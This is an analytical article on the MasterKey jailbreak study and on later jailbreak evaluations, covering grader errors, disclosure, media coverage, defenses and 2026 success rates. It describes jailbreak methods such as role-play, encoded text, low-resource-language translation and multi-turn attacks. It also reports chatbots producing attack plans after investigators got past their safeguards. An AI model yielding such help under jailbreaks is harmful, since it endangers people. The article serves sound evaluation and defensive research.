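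One reason for the gap is that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety restrictions, which would answer harmful questions without a jailbreak. The methods that worked best at getting other models to respond tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided the difficulty of grading harmful answers by training models to refuse harmless questions with known solutions, such as math problems. The jailbreaks it tested got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

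MasterKey's training drew on methods of disguising text, and Souly and colleagues observed that jailbreaks with unusual encodings often seemed to reduce a model's abilities. Deng and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried encryption as a disguise, and they gave it up because the chatbots produced too many false results. Their hand-made prompt also limited each answer to a word or a sentence, so a generated prompt that kept this limit could count as a success even if the answer revealed very little.

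Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models. One method translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the responses back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by a phrase search, but 2.7% when judged by a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. MasterKey's criterion would probably have excluded those 31, since a translation is not an attempt to answer, but it would have counted a vague or wrong attempt as a success.

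Grading errors can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. When *α* is close to zero, the measured rate depends mostly on *f*. If Bard had never given in to a known prompt but the graders had misread 0.43% of its refusals, they would have reported the same 0.43%. The 34-fold increase on Bard is therefore sensitive to small grading errors. MasterKey's 14.51% is much harder to explain this way, unless its prompts produced garbled answers that graders misread far more often.

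Studies disagree about which automated grader is most accurate, so none offers a final correction. *JailMeter* (2026) criticizes StrongREJECT's scores as easily distorted by irrelevant text that jailbreaks add to an answer, and reports 97.27% accuracy for its own grader, also called JailMeter, on its own test set. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels, partly on that same test set, and found that StrongREJECT agreed with people more closely than JailMeter did, while a grader called JADES ranked first. There is more agreement about the direction of the error. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that other grading methods tend to overestimate success, and that failed jailbreaks often produced unhelpful answers.

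The choice of questions also affects the results. Souly and colleagues kept only 3 of the 45 MasterKey questions they considered for their own set. They removed near-duplicates, questions that models answered without a jailbreak, and questions that were vague or impossible to answer. They single out one that asks for classified details of nuclear weapons, which a chatbot should not know. This criticism applies only partly to the 272,000-query test, which left out the scenarios containing the nuclear question and many of the others. But some questions in the test could also be answered harmlessly. MasterKey's success rate was highest for privacy on all four chatbots, and the published sample question for that scenario is about secretly monitoring an employee's computer, which a chatbot could try to answer by describing ordinary workplace monitoring software.

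## Disclosure, vendor responses and later research

Deng and colleagues say that they promptly reported their successful attacks to the companies behind the chatbots, shared all their findings and recommendations, and were working with the companies on testing and possible defenses. They give no dates and describe no reply or fix. They also do not name the companies they contacted, so it is unclear whether Baidu was one of them.

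### What the researchers withheld and what they published

The researchers did not release MasterKey's training data, which included their hand-made prompts, or the prompts that the model wrote. This might be temporary, since they wrote in the introduction that they had decided not to release the full dataset "before issues are properly addressed", but they set no such condition in the appendix.

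The MasterKey researchers printed the hand-made prompt that had worked on all the tested chatbots, which seems to contradict their statement that they do not disclose the exact prompts that can jailbreak the tested models. The prompt asked only for the name of a pornographic website, but a reader could have replaced that question with a more dangerous one.

The paper also lists several ways of disguising text that the researchers found effective and includes templates for the training data. It directs readers to a website for the 85 known prompts and further instructions on training the model. Since Vicuna was openly available, a skilled reader could have tried to build a similar system. The withheld data would have saved that reader time, mainly by supplying prompts that already worked on the better-defended chatbots.

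### The claim that MasterKey could adapt to patches

NTU Singapore announced the study on 28 December 2023, two months before the symposium. The university claimed that the study's process could create a model that writes new jailbreak prompts "even after developers patch their LLMs". It repeated the claim in a shorter web notice, *Using chatbots against themselves to 'jailbreak' each other* (2023).

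The paper does not test this claim. A test would have required measuring MasterKey's success rate, waiting for a company to block the prompts that worked, retraining the model and measuring again. The main success rates date from the July 2023 preprint, so they do not reflect any later patches.

The claim is plausible because the researchers could repeat the reward stage of training after a chatbot changed. But that stage needs some attempts to succeed, and a thorough patch might leave too few successes to learn from. Because MasterKey only rephrases existing prompts, a defense that recognized a familiar scenario regardless of wording could also stop many variants at once.

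Several news reports made stronger claims than the university about whether MasterKey would keep working after patches. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI chatbots to 'jailbreak' rival chatbots* said that MasterKey's ability to learn made developers' fixes "eventually useless". Agomuoh (2024), in *Researchers just unlocked ChatGPT*, wrote that the method got its name because it should work even if companies patched their chatbots or added security. IoT World Today's *AI Jailbreaks* stated as fact that the model could write new prompts after a patch. None of the three articles describes a test of MasterKey on a patched chatbot.

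Some coverage also misdescribed how MasterKey worked. The attacking model was the modified Vicuna, and Bard and Bing Chat were only targets. But Agomuoh wrote that the training let two chatbots learn each other's models. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *NTU researchers develop 'Masterkey' AI to jailbreak ChatGPT and other chatbots* (2024), describes the technique as pitting ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat against each other.

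### No public response from the companies

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have commented publicly on the study. Tom's Hardware and Agomuoh both reported that the researchers had contacted the companies, but neither quoted a reply. Lau (2024) asked the research team questions for the Singapore news site TODAY, but her article, *AI vs AI*, also contains no company response.

Tom's Hardware wrote that large technology companies typically patch jailbreaks once they become public, and hoped they would patch these too. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that any company fixed the weaknesses found in the study. The companies may have replied privately or changed their systems without announcing it.

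Microsoft later discussed a separate jailbreak with almost the same name. According to SecurityWeek, a speaker at Microsoft's Build conference mentioned a technique called Master Key, which the company then renamed Skeleton Key. Microsoft's researchers tested it on models from several companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's statements about this technique are not a response to the NTU study.

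### The recommendations and later defenses

Deng and colleagues recommend four kinds of defense: stronger training of the model to refuse harmful requests, better moderation that includes checks on input, analysis of context to catch disguised text, and automated stress testing. They cover all four in one paragraph and test none. Their supporting references are also weak. They cite a paper on recognizing human actions from skeleton data for supervised training, and a paper on sorting security alerts in computer networks for contextual analysis.

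Some of this advice matches defenses the companies already had or later described, such as OpenAI's refusal training and the classifiers that Microsoft and Google used on prompts and outputs. There is no evidence that the study led to any of these defenses.

The companies described their defenses less specifically in 2026. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) told US government investigators that they continually tested their systems, expanded their safeguards and used several layers of security. Continual testing resembles the fourth recommendation, though ABC News does not report how much of it was automated. Several layers of security would fit the advice to combine a well-trained model with separate moderation, but the reported statements do not specify whether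 any layer analyzes context to detect disguised text.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, saw some of these safeguards in use. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. Removing information suggests a check on output, although the report does not describe the mechanism. Deng and colleagues did not recommend account suspensions, but these can make large automated tests harder to run. The researchers kept their own test of Ernie small partly because Baidu might suspend their accounts.

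Later proposals for stress testing are more detailed. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for Cisco, suggests retesting each new version of a model with the three most successful attack techniques and the three weakest content areas. If any success rate rose by more than three percentage points, the developer could hold the release for review. MasterKey could supply prompts for such tests, as its creators proposed. Liu Yi, a co-author, told Lau that he also hoped the government would use the technique to test commercial applications.

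### The study's place in jailbreak research

The MasterKey study extended Liu and colleagues' earlier work on ChatGPT to other companies' chatbots and automated the writing of new prompts. Deng and colleagues contrast their study with earlier research, such as a multi-step attack that extracted personal information from ChatGPT. They say this research mostly showed that jailbreaks were possible. The contrast is too strong, because their own earlier study had measured success rates over thousands of queries.

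Researchers distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks the task a model is meant to perform, but not all of them define the two the same way. In Cisco's classification, direct prompt injection includes changing a model's instructions and disguising text, while jailbreaking involves manipulating context or meaning. MasterKey's prompts combined role-play with disguised text, so they could fall into both categories.

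Souly and colleagues made the most direct later criticism of the study's materials, rejecting most of its questions when they built their own benchmark. Conley and Chang do not discuss MasterKey, but their main criticism of safety benchmarks also applies to it. They argue that single-prompt, single-response tests miss how attackers behave, since a real attacker can rephrase a refused request, split it into steps or build up to it gradually. MasterKey's main test did not measure what happened if the attacker continued the conversation after a refusal.

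Researchers have since used language models to run attacks that adapt during a conversation. Conley and Chang cite one system that succeeded more than 90% of the time within five turns.

### How well chatbots resisted attacks in 2026

Google has since renamed Bard to Gemini, and Microsoft has renamed Bing Chat to Copilot. The models behind these services have also changed, so the 2023 success rates do not describe the current products.

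Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. They also ran 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's responses. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on seven of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
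|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Longer conversations made most of these models more vulnerable, but all three of Amazon's Nova models in the study resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts. Newer or larger models were not always safer. In longer conversations, attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved attackers' success rate, a larger difference than the gap between many of the models.

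Role-play, the basis of most of the older prompts in the MasterKey study, was still effective. It had the highest success rate of the five conversation strategies Conley and Chang compared, at 29.89% across all models. Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%.

The conversation results are less precise than the single-prompt ones. Conley and Chang estimate the margin of error on a success rate *p* from *n* attacks as 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the attacks were spread evenly, each model received about 466, which gives Gemini 3 Pro a margin of about 4 percentage points. But this formula assumes that the attacks were independent, and each conversation contained nearly five. If all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 9 points. Neither margin is large enough to explain Gemini's rise from 18.10% to 73.35%.

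The study's larger limitation is that it tested models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. A company's filters might block many of these attacks. Conley and Chang also chose test prompts partly because the prompts were likely to succeed, and did not recheck the existing labels marking each attack as a success or failure.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested finished products by covertly using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. They randomly assigned each service either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four safeguard systems reacted, but the investigators got past them with common techniques, and each service produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible, a stricter standard than MasterKey's.

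The GAO result is strong evidence that a determined user could get dangerous help from these services at the time. ABC News reported that the investigators ran the experiment only once per service, so the result does not measure how often an attempt would succeed. The GAO did not disclose which service produced which result. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

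Neither test included Microsoft's Copilot. A third test, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN, covered Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and seven other chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that all the chatbots except Claude and Snapchat's My AI helped in more than half of their responses. This test examined how chatbots treated users who seemed to be planning violence, so it provides little evidence of how well they resist jailbreak prompts.

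### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to set these results beside MasterKey's average success rate of 21.58%, but the tests counted different things.

| Test | What it tested | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, 2023 | Four chatbot services | Single queries that drew an attempted answer | 21.58% on average |
| Conley and Chang, 2026 | 15 models without product filters | Attacks marked as successful, from single prompts or conversations | 2.19–64.91% for single prompts; 7.89–88.30% in conversation |
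| GAO, 2026 | Four chatbot services | Feasible attack plans, after up to 12 hours of work | Four of four |
| CCDH and CNN, 2025 | Ten chatbot services | Responses that helped a simulated attacker | Eight services helped more than half the time |

The success rates reported by MasterKey and by Conley and Chang don't show whether OpenAI's models became more resistant to jailbreaks, because the questions, attacks and grading all differed, and Conley and Chang tested GPT-5.4 without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards. MasterKey's prompts succeeded in 14.47% of queries on GPT-4. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 2.74% for single prompts, which would suggest that the models had become about five times as resistant, but 24.68% in conversation, which would suggest that they had become less resistant.

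The GAO's four successes are even harder to compare with a rate per query, because its investigators could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.74% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 94% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from refusals and a company may suspend the account. Even so, a chatbot could refuse nearly every request and still fail a test like the GAO's.
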